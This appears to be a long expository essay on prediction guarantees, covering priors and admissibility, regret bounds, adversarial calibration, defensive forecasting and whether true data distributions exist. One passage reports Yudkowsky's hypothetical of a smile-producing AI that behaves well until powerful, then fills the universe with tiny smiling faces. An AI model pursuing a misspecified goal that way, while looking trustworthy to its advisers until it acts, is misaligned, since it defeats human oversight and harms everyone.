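A procedure is inadmissible if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. Of the four procedures, only guessing the opposite kind is inadmissible.

We can plot each procedure as a point, with its error rate in wet months on one axis and in dry months on the other. By choosing between procedures at random, the office can also reach any point between them, so the points it can reach form a convex region. An admissible procedure lies on the lower left edge of this region, where we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it. The slope of the line determines a weight w between 0 and 1, and no procedure has a lower value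 of

w × (error rate in wet months) + (1 − w) × (error rate in dry months)

than the one at that point. A Bayesian who thinks that the month is wet with probability w would minimize the same quantity. Every admissible procedure here is therefore the best choice for some prior. With infinitely many possible distributions, and under fairly general conditions, every admissible procedure corresponds to a prior or to a limit of priors.

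Bayesians argue that anyone who uses a sensible procedure already behaves as if they had a prior, so they might as well state it and ask whether it is plausible. Doing this is a good way to expose hidden assumptions, but a procedure can correspond to a prior that its user does not believe.

In the example, guessing the kind that matches the day is the best choice for every w from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who is nearly sure the month is wet and someone who is nearly sure it is dry would use the same procedure, so we can't infer what someone believes from the procedure they use. The correspondence also depends on the losses. An office that always guesses "wet" may think that at least 90% of months are wet, or it may think that only half are but that missing a wet month is more than nine times as bad as missing a dry one.

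Sometimes hardly anyone could believe the corresponding prior. When 12 of 30 days are wet, the usual estimate of the chance of rain is 12/30. If we measure loss by squared error, this estimate is the limit of the best estimates under a series of priors that put increasing probability near 0 and 1. A prior that gives an estimate of 40.01% puts about 95% of its probability on places where it rains on fewer than 1% of days or more than 99%. People who divide 12 by 30 don't expect most places to be that dry or that wet.

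Another common procedure minimizes the largest expected squared error over all possible chances of rain. If k of n days are wet, its estimate is

(k + √n/2) / (n + √n).

This is the best choice for a prior that depends on n. With 10,000 days, the prior puts about 95% probability on a chance of rain between 40% and 60%, but with four days it spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 1. A belief about the weather should not depend on how many days the office plans to record, but this prior does because it is a byproduct of protecting against the worst case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that most people who use Bayesian methods in machine learning also choose priors partly for practical reasons, such as easier computation or better performance in the worst case.

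Admissibility is also a weak recommendation. An office that always puts the chance of rain at 37%, without looking at its data, has an admissible procedure, because no other procedure is as good when the chance really is 37%.

Leonard Savage, who proved the theorem about means with Bahadur, was a leading advocate of the Bayesian approach. Lucien Le Cam, in *A Note on Metastatistics* (1977), called that approach "too naive for many purposes" and thought the only relevant precept was "Do the best you can." Some Bayesians don't rely on Wald's theorem. They argue instead that degrees of belief are coherent only if they follow the rules of probability.

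A prior lets the clinic calculate a finite interval for its average wait from 100 records, because it can give waits of more than a year very little probability. The interval depends on that judgment, and at the altered clinic it would usually miss the true mean. But the clinic doesn't need a prior to rule out such waits. If it knows that everyone leaves within ten hours, it can use Hoeffding's inequality without assigning probabilities to the remaining distributions.

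## Can predictions be guaranteed when the data are not random at all?

The guarantees so far have relied on i.i.d. data, exchangeability or randomization by an investigator. The weather office has none of these, since wet days come in runs and the climate changes. It can still prove guarantees about its forecasts if it measures its losses relative to those of other forecasters rather than in absolute terms. The theory treats the weather as an individual sequence, a fixed and arbitrary series of wet and dry days with no probabilities attached.

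### A game against nature

We can describe forecasting as a game. Each evening the office announces a number p between 0 and 1. Nature, which stands for whatever determines the weather, then reveals y, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The office's loss is |p − y|, so a forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. We allow Nature to know the office's method and choose the worst possible weather, because a guarantee that holds in that case holds however the weather is actually determined.

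No method can guarantee a low loss in this game. If it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, the office loses at least 0.5 every day. The office therefore compares itself with a set of experts, which can be people, computer models or simple rules such as "the same as yesterday". It sees their forecasts before making its own. The office's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight.

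Copying whichever expert has the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose one expert always forecasts rain and another always forecasts a dry day, and the office chooses "dry" when they are tied. If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, the office is wrong every day. Each expert is wrong on only half of the days, so after 1,000 days the regret is 500. Any predictable method that forecasts only 0% or 100% has the same weakness, because some sequence of weather makes it wrong every day, while one of these two experts is right at least half the time. The office therefore has to divide its trust among the experts rather than follow one at a time.

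### Exponential weights

The exponential-weights algorithm gives each expert a weight of exp(−γ × total loss so far) and forecasts the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. The number γ determines how quickly an expert loses influence. With N experts and n days, a good choice is γ = √(8 ln N / n), which is 0.136 for 10 experts and 1,000 days. At that value, an expert that is completely wrong on one day loses about 13% of its weight.

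Suppose one of ten experts has an average loss of 0.2 and the other nine have an average loss of 0.5. After 20 days, the good expert has 20% of the total weight, and after 100 days it has 87%.

Wasserman gives a short proof that the average regret is at most √(ln N / 2n), whatever the weather does. The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at N. On any day, W shrinks by the factor

Σ wⱼ exp(−γ × lossⱼ),

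where wⱼ is expert j's share of the weight. An inequality of Hoeffding's implies that if all losses lie between 0 and 1, this factor is at most exp(−γm + γ²/8), where m is the weighted average of the experts' losses. With absolute loss, m equals the office's own loss, because the office forecasts the weighted average and nobody's forecast can be on the far side of 0 or 1. If L is the office's total loss after n days, then

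W ≤ N exp(−γL + nγ²/8).

W also includes the best expert's weight, so if that expert's total loss is L*,

W ≥ exp(−γL*).

Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/γ + nγ/8.

The recommended γ makes the two terms on the right equal, and their sum is √(n ln N / 2). For 10 experts and 1,000 days this is 33.9, so the average regret is at most 0.034. If the best expert has an average loss of 0.2, the office's is at most 0.234, in a drought, in a monsoon or against a malicious opponent. The proof borrows an inequality from probability theory, but only because the shares wⱼ are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do. It says nothing about how likely rain is. (An office that doesn't know n in advance can reduce γ as the days pass, which makes the bound somewhat larger.)

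The number of experts again appears only inside a logarithm. With a billion experts, the bound for 1,000 days is 0.102, and bringing it back to 0.034 takes 9,000 days.

The bound can't be much lower. Suppose fair coin tosses decide each day's outcome and each of the ten experts' predictions. The office then has an expected average loss of 0.5 whatever method it uses, but the luckiest of the ten experts has an expected average loss of about 0.476 over 1,000 days. So no method can guarantee an average regret below about 0.024.

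With squared error, luck of this kind matters much less. If the outcomes are coin tosses, a forecast of 50% loses 0.25 every day, while an expert who guesses 0% or 100% loses 0.5 on average. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2018) proves that the office can keep its total regret below (ln N)/2 for any number of days, which is 1.15 for ten experts. The office has to combine the forecasts in a particular way to achieve this, since a plain weighted average only guarantees a total regret below 4.6.

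### What it costs to drop the i.i.d. assumption

With 1,000 rules and 2,120 days, the exponential-weights bound is about 4 percentage points. This equals the earlier bound on the expected excess error of empirical risk minimization, which required i.i.d. data. But the earlier bound applies to future days, whereas regret compares losses on days the office has already forecast.

If the data turn out to be i.i.d., the office can convert its guarantee about regret into one about risk, using a method described in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025). The office saves the predictor that its algorithm used each day, picks one of the saved predictors at random, and uses it from then on. The office had fixed each predictor before it saw that day's outcome, so the predictor's expected loss on that day equals its risk. The expected risk of the randomly chosen predictor is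 therefore at most the lowest risk among the experts plus the average regret.

Some infinite sets of rules can be learned from i.i.d. data but not from data that nature chooses to defeat the forecaster. The rules "predict rain if the pressure is below c" have VC dimension 1, so they are easy to learn from i.i.d. data. Suppose nature also chooses the pressure. Each evening it picks the midpoint of the range of cutoffs c that have been right every day so far. If the office forecasts a chance of rain below 50%, nature sends rain, and the cutoffs above that pressure remain perfect. Otherwise it sends a dry day, and the cutoffs below remain perfect. The office loses at least 0.5 every day, yet some rule in the set has made no errors.

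This strategy requires pressures measured with unlimited precision. If the office records pressure to one decimal place over a range of 100 units, only about 1,000 of the rules are distinct, and the average regret over 1,000 days is at most 0.059.

### Calibration against an opponent

Forecasts with low regret can still be poorly calibrated. People who hear "70%" may expect rain on about 70% of the days with that forecast, which is what calibration requires. For each probability p that the office has used, we take the absolute difference between the number of wet days that followed that forecast and p times the number of days with that forecast. The total calibration error is the sum of these differences.

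If the office's method is deterministic, some sequence of weather will make it fail, as the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1985. In his example, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so each day adds at least 0.5 to the total error. Anyone who knows the method can calculate its forecasts in advance and write down the whole sequence before the first day.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that the weather office can keep its forecasts calibrated in the long run by choosing them partly at random. An adversary who controls the weather may know the office's method and probabilities, but has to choose each day's weather before seeing the random number drawn that day.

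A technique that Perdomo and Recht trace to a 1999 paper by Foster shows why this helps. Suppose the office forecasts only multiples of 10%. So far, it has rained on six more of the 40% days than the forecasts implied, and on three fewer of the 50% days. The office picks its next forecast at random, choosing 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the larger imbalance gets the smaller probability.

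To see what nature can achieve, we add up the squares of all the imbalances. Rain increases the imbalance by 0.6 if the office drew 40% and by 0.5 if it drew 50%. Apart from a small term of less than 1, the expected change in the sum of squares is

2 × (1/3 × 6 × 0.6 − 2/3 × 3 × 0.5) = 0.4.

If the day is dry, it is

2 × (−1/3 × 6 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 3 × 0.5) = 0.4.

Nature gains the same small amount either way, and a finer grid of forecasts makes that amount smaller. If some value has no imbalance, the office forecasts that value. Otherwise, it can always find such a pair of neighboring values, because 0% can't have had too few wet days and 100% can't have had too many, so the imbalance changes sign somewhere between them.

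Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains the more general reason using game theory. If the office knew nature's strategy, which is the probability of rain that day, it could announce that probability. The minimax theorem implies that a player who could do well against any known strategy also has a randomized strategy that does well without knowing the opponent's. This proves that a calibrated method exists but doesn't provide a practical one.

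Using more forecast values reduces the error from the coarseness of the grid but increases the error from imbalances. Zhang describes a classical method that uses m values over T days, for which these errors are of order T/m and √(mT). For 1,000 days, ten values make both terms 100, or an average of 0.1 a day, up to a constant factor. In general, the best choice of m gives a total error of order T^(2/3). Nobody improved on this exponent until 2025. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the best explicit exponent so far, 0.6629. The best possible exponent is still unknown, but it cannot be below 0.5439.

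All the probability in this guarantee comes from the office's own random numbers. The guarantee also requires that the outcome not depend on the draw. This holds for the weather, which a broadcast forecast doesn't change, but it can fail when people respond to the forecast. If the clinic announced the probability of a busy morning, patients could come exactly when it was below 50%, and randomizing would not help.

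A forecaster who knows nothing about weather can be calibrated, so calibration is weak evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before every wet day and 0% before every dry one, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average squared errors are 0 and 0.25.

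### Forecasts that correct past errors

The office can also avoid Dawid's trap without random numbers if it accepts slightly less than exact calibration. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018), which dates from 2005, shows how to choose each forecast so that errors can't build up, whatever happens next.

In the simplest case, the office wants only its average forecast to match the overall frequency of rain. Let S be the number of wet days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. After one more day,

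(new S)² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

The office can prevent the middle term from being positive. If S is positive, the office forecasts 100%, so y − p is 0 or −1. Otherwise, it forecasts 0%, so y − p is 0 or 1. S² therefore grows by at most 1 a day. After T days, S is between −√T and √T, so the average forecast is within 1/√T of the frequency of rain.

Perdomo and Recht point out that this rule repeats yesterday's weather. S starts at 0. When S is 0, the office forecasts 0%, so S rises to 1 if it rains and stays at 0 if it doesn't. When S is 1, the office forecasts 100%, so S stays at 1 if it rains and falls to 0 if it doesn't. S is always 1 after a wet day and 0 after a dry one, so the average forecast is within 1/T of the frequency of rain, a much better bound than 1/√T. After 1,000 days the difference is at most a tenth of a percentage point. No method can guarantee a difference smaller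 than 1/(2T), because the office has to make its last forecast before it knows the last outcome.

But if rain and sun alternate, the forecasts are wrong every day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Weather | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry |
| S afterwards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average forecast is 50% and it rains on 50% of the days, so the office passes the only test it set itself.

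Vovk and his coauthors express stricter tests as gambling strategies. A gambler bets at the odds implied by the forecast, and a stake of s on rain earns s(y − p). A gambler could win every day against the forecasts in the table by betting on rain when the forecast is 0% and against rain when it is 100%.

Suppose the gambler must tell the office beforehand the stake s(p) for each possible forecast p, and that s(p) changes continuously with p. The office can then prevent the gambler from ever winning. Because s(p) is continuous, it is either zero for some forecast or has the same sign for all of them. If it is zero for some forecast, the office announces that forecast. If the gambler would bet on rain at every forecast, the office announces 100%, where a bet on rain can't win. If the gambler would bet against rain at every forecast, the office announces 0%, where a bet against rain can't win.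 For the gambler in the example, the stake changes sign somewhere between 0% and 100%, so the office announces the forecast where it is zero.

A gambler can also test for calibration by basing bets on past errors from days with similar forecasts. The office then looks for a forecast near which its past errors cancel out. Vovk and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. During the coin tosses, the forecasts were almost the same as the running frequency of ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, while the running frequency would still have been about 25% after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the forecasts rose but paused around 50%.

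Against Dawid's strategy, these forecasts approach 50%. It always rains after a forecast just below 50% and stays dry after one just above, but nobody who reads the forecasts with limited precision could notice this pattern. The gambler can't exploit it either, because a stake that varies continuously with the forecast can't be large at 49.9999% and have the opposite sign at 50%.

Researchers measure this weaker requirement with smooth calibration error, which gives nearby forecasts nearly equal weights when adding up their errors. According to *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026), one deterministic method guarantees that its forecasts over T days could be made perfectly calibrated by changing them by a total of at most 2√T + 1. For 1,000 days, this is an average of at most about 6.4 percentage points per forecast.

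Ji and Gu prove that no method can improve on the order √T. In their proof, the chance of rain rises when there has been more rain than the office forecast and falls when there has been less. To correct an excess of rain, the office must forecast above the raised chance, which makes its high forecasts too high. If the office lets the excess reach √T/3, it rains every day from then on, and the excess can never shrink. Coin tosses would not be enough for the proof, because the office could offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts that add little error.

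### Weather that looks drawn from the forecasts

If the office's forecasts were the true chances of rain, a forecast of p would have an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Defensive forecasting can bring the office's actual average squared error close to the average of p(1 − p) over its forecasts, even if the weather is not random.

Here, a test is a function f(x, p, y) of the information x available on a given day, the forecast probability of rain p, and the outcome y. Forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a set of tests if each test's average on the actual weather is close to the average expected if it rained each day independently with that day's forecast probability p.

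To achieve this, the office chooses a list of features Φ(x, p), which are numbers that depend continuously on the forecast, such as 1, p itself and the pressure. Defensive forecasting makes the average of Φ(x, p)(y − p) over T days a list of numbers whose length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most M/√T, where M is the greatest possible length of Φ. Perdomo and Recht's lemma covers every test for which

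f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0) = v · Φ(x, p),

where v is a fixed list of coefficients. The average of the test on the actual weather is then within M‖v‖/√T of its expected average under the imagined coin tosses, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.

The proof uses the fact that y is 0 or 1, so f(x, p, y) equals f(x, p, 0) + y[f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0)]. Replacing y with p gives the expected value under the coin toss. The actual value minus the expected value is (y − p) times v · Φ(x, p), and defensive forecasting has already made the average of this small.

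For squared error, f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0) is 1 − 2p, so the features 1 and p are enough, with coefficients 1 and −2. M is √2 and ‖v‖ is √5, so after 1,000 days the actual average squared error is within 0.1 of the average of p(1 − p). The rule that repeats yesterday's weather fails this test on alternating weather, because its forecasts of 0% and 100% imply an average squared error of 0 but the actual average is 1. The method with two features starts with the same five wrong forecasts. It then forecasts 50%, 22% and 62% and moves slowly toward 50%, where the implied and actual averages would both be 0.25.

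Outcome indistinguishability also leads to a regret bound. If the weather were coin tosses with the forecast chances, no constant forecast could have a lower expected squared error than the office's forecasts. By the lemma, a constant forecast's actual and expected average squared errors differ by at most 0.045 after 1,000 days. The office's actual average is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145 above that of the best constant forecast. Exponential weights give tighter bounds, but the office can add features to make the same forecasts satisfy many other tests.

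### Prediction ranges without exchangeability

The clinic can use similar methods for its prediction ranges. With standard conformal prediction, the winter epidemic reduced coverage from 90% to 68%. Online conformal prediction changes the limit after each patient. For example, the clinic could raise the limit by 9 minutes if the patient waited longer than the limit and lower it by 1 minute otherwise.

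The guarantee for this rule follows from arithmetic. After T patients, of whom K waited longer than their limits, the limit has changed by 9K − (T − K), or 10K − T, minutes. If no wait exceeds 600 minutes, the limit always stays between −1 and 609, because it falls whenever it is above 600 and rises whenever it is below zero. So 10K − T is always between −610 and 610. After 10,000 patients, the share who waited longer than their limit is therefore within 0.61 percentage points of 10%, whatever order the waits came in. When the epidemic starts, the limit at first rises by about two minutes per patient on average.

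But a method can satisfy this guarantee without providing any useful information. Perdomo and Recht describe one that doesn't use the outcomes at all. In the clinic example, it would predict "at most 600 minutes" for nine patients in ten and "less than zero minutes" for the tenth, which gives almost exactly 90% coverage.

The clinic can rule this out by also requiring 90% coverage among patients who were told a similar limit, or within groups such as busy and quiet mornings. Perdomo and Recht meet these requirements by choosing randomly between two nearly equal limits, much as in the calibration method. But they have to assume some randomness in the data: each wait must come from a distribution that doesn't concentrate too much probability in a narrow range. That distribution can be different for every patient and can be chosen with knowledge of the clinic's method.

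### Are these assumptions weaker than a prior?

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses regret bounds to answer the charge that non-Bayesian methods need strong assumptions. He gives the example of a bettor who sees other people's bets before each horse race. With enough races, the bettor is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best of these people, even if there are a billion of them and their successes are correlated in complicated ways.

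Steinhardt compares the assumptions behind regret bounds and Bayesian methods. A regret bound guarantees that a method will do nearly as well as a good predictor, assuming the set contains at least one. If the prior generated the data, no other method will do better on average than the Bayesian one. Steinhardt thinks this Bayesian assumption is rarely true. Because Bayesian methods often work anyway, he concludes that they must rely on some other, unstated assumption.

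A regret bound does ask for less. It holds even if every expert is bad, although it is then of little use. It also tolerates poor judgment about which experts deserve trust. Suppose the office starts with unequal weights and gives the expert who turns out to be best only a thousandth of the total. The term (ln N)/γ becomes (ln 1,000)/γ, and with the same γ as before, the average regret over 1,000 days is at most 0.068 instead of 0.034. Initial weights resemble a prior, but the office doesn't have to believe that they describe how the weather arises. (Under log loss, the two methods coincide, since exponential weights with γ = 1 are ordinary Bayesian updating.)

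Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends Bayesian reasoning as a general theory of knowledge, replied with a case where past performance misleads. An AI whose goal is to produce smiles has always done so by making people happy. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces instead. Advisers who trusted the AI and those who didn't could have equally good records until that day, so weights based on past losses would not favor those who were right. The bound also assumes a limit on each day's loss, but here one loss outweighs everything before it and leaves no later rounds to recover in.

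Steinhardt suggested giving the system an option to ask the programmers, at a small fixed penalty. The system would choose this option whenever it was more than slightly uncertain. He also answered that without assumptions, nobody could rule out that moving a speck of dust would destroy the universe, and that a Bayesian deals with this possibility only by giving it a low prior probability. This is a fair reply to the claim that Bayesians have solved the problem, but it implies that a regret bound doesn't solve it either.

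The same difficulty arises with ordinary weather. Suppose the office keeps separate records for days after rain and days after dry weather, and forecasts whatever happened the last time the previous day was the same. If wet and dry days alternate, the office is wrong on the first day and right on every day after that. But if the weather follows the pattern wet, wet, dry, dry, the office is wrong every day, though it could have predicted the pattern by looking at the last two days. Perdomo and Recht conclude that forecasts are only as good as the baseline the forecaster chooses to compete with, and that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

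The office cannot avoid the choice by including every pattern, because the bound on regret grows with the number of rules. There are 16 rules that predict rain or no rain from the last two days, and exponential weights can compete with all of them over 1,000 days with an average regret of at most 0.037. For the last five days there are about four billion rules, and the bound is 0.105. For the last ten days there are 2^1,024 rules, and the bound is 0.60, which is useless because the office could guarantee an average loss of 0.5 by forecasting 50% every day.

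## Is there a true distribution behind the data?

Most of learning theory assumes that a distribution generates the data, though regret bounds do not. In *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argued that no such distribution exists when the data describe people, and that assuming one misleads those who build and use predictors. The latest version, published in 2026, adds an experiment on incomes.

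### Which population, and which years?

A true distribution could be the complete record of a population. Suppose we want the probability that a person in the UK with certain attributes will commit a crime within a year. With complete records, we could define it as the share of such people who did. But we would have to choose which years to include, and when the description is detailed, that choice can change the answer a lot. At the clinic, perhaps two of the four patients over 80 who came late on a Friday last year waited more than an hour, compared with six of 50 over the last ten years. The "true" probability would then be 50% based on last year's records and 12% based on all ten years.

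Höltgen and Williamson give the example of people with very high incomes and otherwise excellent credit profiles. Among millions of borrowers, only three fit one such description exactly, and two of them happened to default. A bank would be foolish to refuse the next such applicant because of this 2/3 default rate, since one more case would change it to 1/2 or 3/4. Lenders want patterns that also hold for new loans.

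A defender of true distributions can reply that a distribution describes Fisher's hypothetical infinite population, not a record of what happened. The three borrowers are a tiny sample from that population, so the example doesn't rule out a true default chance of 1%. Höltgen and Williamson object that nobody can observe such a population. They add that quantum physics doesn't supply the missing probabilities. Even if the world is indeterministic, the quantum probability of heads could differ from one toss of a coin to the next, and nobody could calculate it.

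Their experiment shows that the choice of years matters in practice. They used the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to train logistic regression and gradient boosting models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each model trained on half of the 2017 records had a partner trained on the same records plus others from 2014 to 2016. Adding the earlier records changed about 10% of the predictions by at least 10%, but accuracy changed little.

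The partner model also had roughly four times as much data, so estimation error may explain part of the difference. Comparing models trained on equal numbers of records would separate the two causes. But in another test, models trained on 2014 data from the four largest states did worse in each later year, so the relationship between people's attributes and their incomes probably changed.

Someone who believes in true distributions could assign a different one to each year. Höltgen and Williamson answer that if each probability depends on two or three people, it can change almost arbitrarily from one year to the next. That is a good argument against very detailed descriptions but a weaker one against broad descriptions, since the share of all patients who wait more than an hour may be quite stable.

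### The reference class problem

Even when the population and the years are fixed, a person fits many descriptions. Suppose a patient comes to the clinic on a Monday with a sprained ankle. The clinic's records show that 40% of Monday patients and 20% of patients with sprained ankles waited more than half an hour. Only two earlier patients came on a Monday with a sprained ankle, and one of them waited that long. The new patient's chance of a long wait could therefore be 40%, 20% or 50%. If the clinic adds her age and hour of arrival to the description, she may be the only person who fits it.

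Hans Reichenbach discussed this difficulty in 1949, and philosophers call it the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), by the philosopher Alan Hájek, divides it in two. The metaphysical problem is which figure is the patient's real probability. Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion, so that a 40% chance of a long wait given a Monday doesn't contradict a 20% chance given a sprained ankle. The epistemological problem is which figure should guide the patient's expectations, and Hájek concedes that it remains.

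*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) adds that a description doesn't determine the probability either, because different mortality tables can give different death rates for the same kind of person. But Höltgen doesn't consider the freedom to choose a defect. A clinic that schedules staff by weekday needs accurate figures for Mondays, while a nurse who treats injuries needs accurate figures for ankle injuries.

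One of Höltgen's examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. They presumably took the figure from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to regard it as her own risk, as long as people understand that the figure depends on how her doctors classified her.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can use the same description of each person, be equally accurate on average, and still disagree about individuals. Höltgen and Williamson cite Jamelle Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who in 2023 compared models of the same type whose loss was close to the lowest possible. On data about loan defaults, rearrests and medical diagnoses, the models' predictions for an individual often differed by 20 to 40 percentage points.

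Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured this disagreement for ovarian cancer. They estimated the risk that a tumor was malignant for each of 100 patients, with 59,400 models that all used the same six inputs. To produce the models, they combined 33 ways of building a model, six ways of measuring inputs and handling missing values, and training data from three hospitals. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples.

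The models were about equally good at telling malignant tumors from benign ones. On average, a model gave a patient with cancer a higher risk than a patient without it in 92–93% of such pairs. Yet when each model had 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and for one patient they spanned 99. If doctors refer patients for specialized surgery when the risk is at least 10%, many models would also lead to different decisions:

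| What varies between models | Conflict with the majority, 400 training patients | Conflict with the majority, 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random training sample | 6% | 1% |
| Also the modeling choices, measurements and hospital | 12% | 11% |

More data removes most of the disagreement in the first row but hardly any in the second. The large training sets were synthetic, generated from the records of 1,022 real patients. Even if true distributions exist, we would expect some disagreement, because patients in Leuven, Rome and Malmö may really differ.

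Two models can be equally accurate and still make very different predictions. Suppose every patient has a 30% chance of a long wait. Model A predicts 20% for half of the patients and 40% for the other half, and model B does the reverse. Both have an expected squared error of 0.22, barely above the lowest possible value of 0.21, but their predictions differ by 20 percentage points for every patient. A low average loss is therefore poor evidence that a model's predictions match the true probabilities. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that there is no true probability, since one exists in this example.

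The clinic could settle this dispute by looking at the half of the patients to whom A gives 20%. It would find that 30% of them had long waits, so both models need correcting. Some algorithms repeat this kind of check and correction. Höltgen and Williamson object that the algorithms' guarantees assume an endless supply of people of each kind, and so don't apply to someone whose profile is unique.

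Population records may also fit several accounts of individual risk. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) concludes that meaningful individual predictions require strong assumptions about the mechanisms behind the records. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are in a quick line, where each has a 20% chance per minute of being called, and half are in a slow line, where the chance is 2%. Among all waiting patients, the chance of being called is 11% in the first minute. After ten minutes it is 4%, because most of those still waiting are in the slow line. Records that omit the lines would look the same if every patient's own chance had fallen from 11% to 4%.

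These limits matter when an institution uses a model to make decisions about people. The Austrian public employment service used logistic regression to help allocate job training, and told its critics that the predictions follow "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If average accuracy can't show that a model has found each person's real chances, the service has to defend its choice of data, inputs and model on other grounds.

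### An urn of past and future cases

Predictors often work on new cases, and a common distribution behind old and new cases would explain why. Höltgen and Williamson offer another explanation. They treat all cases, past and future, as fixed facts in an imaginary urn. The training data are a sample drawn without replacement, and the predictor has to do well on the cases left in the urn.

We can count how often a sample would be misleading. Suppose the urn holds 20 days, 10 of them wet, and the weather office trains on 10 of the 20. There are 184,756 ways to choose the training days.

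| Wet days in training and in the remainder | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 63,504 |
| 4 and 6, or 6 and 4 | 88,200 |
| 3 and 7, or 7 and 3 | 28,800 |
| 2 and 8, or 8 and 2 | 4,050 |
| 1 and 9, or 9 and 1 | 200 |
| 0 and 10, or 10 and 0 | 2 |

If the office always predicts a dry day, its error rates on the two halves differ by at most 40 points for 97.7% of the choices. With more days, the error rates are close for nearly every choice.

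Höltgen and Williamson extend this to a whole set of rules by adapting the original VC bound. Let l be the number of training cases, h the VC dimension of the rules, and ε the acceptable difference between the error rate in training and the error rate on the remaining cases. If at least l cases remain and l is greater than 2/ε, the proportion of choices for which any rule exceeds that difference is less than

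9 × (2l)^h / h! × exp(−ε²l/4).

As in the original proof, they compare the training set with a second set of the same size. But here the second set also comes from the urn, and they count the ways of dividing the 2l cases instead of calculating a probability.

The rules "predict rain if the pressure is below c" have VC dimension 1. For the difference to be at most 5 percentage points in 95% of the choices, the bound requires about 25,700 training days, or 70 years of records, and the urn must contain at least 70 further years. The constants are crude, so the theorem is more useful for explaining learning than for deciding how much data to collect.

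Höltgen (2026) gives a similar count for forecasts. Suppose an office's forecasts are on average 20 points too high across all the days in the urn. The forecasts would be less than 5 points too high on average in at most 10.5% of the possible samples of 200 days, and in at most 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 days.

### From proportions to probabilities

These results are arithmetic, so they hold whatever the weather. But the days come in calendar order. If the first ten fall in a dry season and the last ten in a wet one, the actual choice is one of the two in the last row of the table, and the results for the other 184,754 choices don't help the office.

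Inferring that the actual choice is probably harmless because most choices are harmless assumes that all the choices are equally probable, which is the same as assuming exchangeability. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge in a footnote that their proportion becomes a probability under that assumption. Höltgen likewise writes that the urn is a sensible model only if there is reason to believe the sample is unbiased.

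The meaning of "most" also depends on which possibilities we count. Suppose the office knows that the weather changes only once in the 20 days. Then only two orders are possible, dry days first or wet days first, and both are as misleading as an order can be.

*guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that a guarantee implies an assumption. A reader replies in the comments that some guarantees come from "fancy counting arguments" and assume nothing about how the data arose. The reader is right about the count, but an office that uses the count to predict next year's weather still needs an assumption.

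The urn still has an advantage, because it makes the office specify its population and ask how cases got into the records. Höltgen and Williamson use an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. Give each of the N cases in the urn a number, such as 1 if the predictor is wrong about it and 0 if it is right. The average over the l recorded cases minus the average over the whole urn is exactly

ρ × √[(N − l)/l] × σ,

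where σ is the standard deviation of the numbers and ρ is the correlation between a case's number and whether it is in the records.

Suppose the urn holds a million cases, the records contain 10,000 of them, and the predictor is wrong on 20% of the whole urn, so σ is 0.4. If hard cases are slightly less likely to reach the records, so that ρ is −0.01, the recorded error rate is 16%. If the records were drawn at random, the recorded rate would typically differ from the true rate by 0.4 percentage points. The 10,000 records therefore estimate the error rate about as accurately as 100 random draws would. The office can't calculate ρ without the missing cases, but it can investigate why they are missing.

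### When the investigator draws the lots

Survey statisticians can justify treating all possible samples as equally probable, because they choose the sample themselves. In the 1920s they considered two methods about equally good. Random sampling selects people or groups by lot, while purposive selection picks groups whose averages match the population's known averages. Neyman (1934) argued in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that only random sampling is suitable for general use, since there is "no room for probabilities" where nothing is random.

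Neyman's main example came from Italy, where the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to decide which records of the 1921 census to keep before officials destroyed the rest. They chose 29 of 214 districts, and these 29 together matched the country on seven characteristics. Their averages for other characteristics often agreed poorly with the national ones.

For a survey of Polish workers, Neyman recommended drawing lots instead. The survey divided Poland's 123,383 small census districts into 113 groups, called strata, and drew 1,621 districts at random from these groups. The full census results were not yet available for comparison, but Neyman could calculate that errors in the resulting tables would stay below 4.5% with a probability of 99%.

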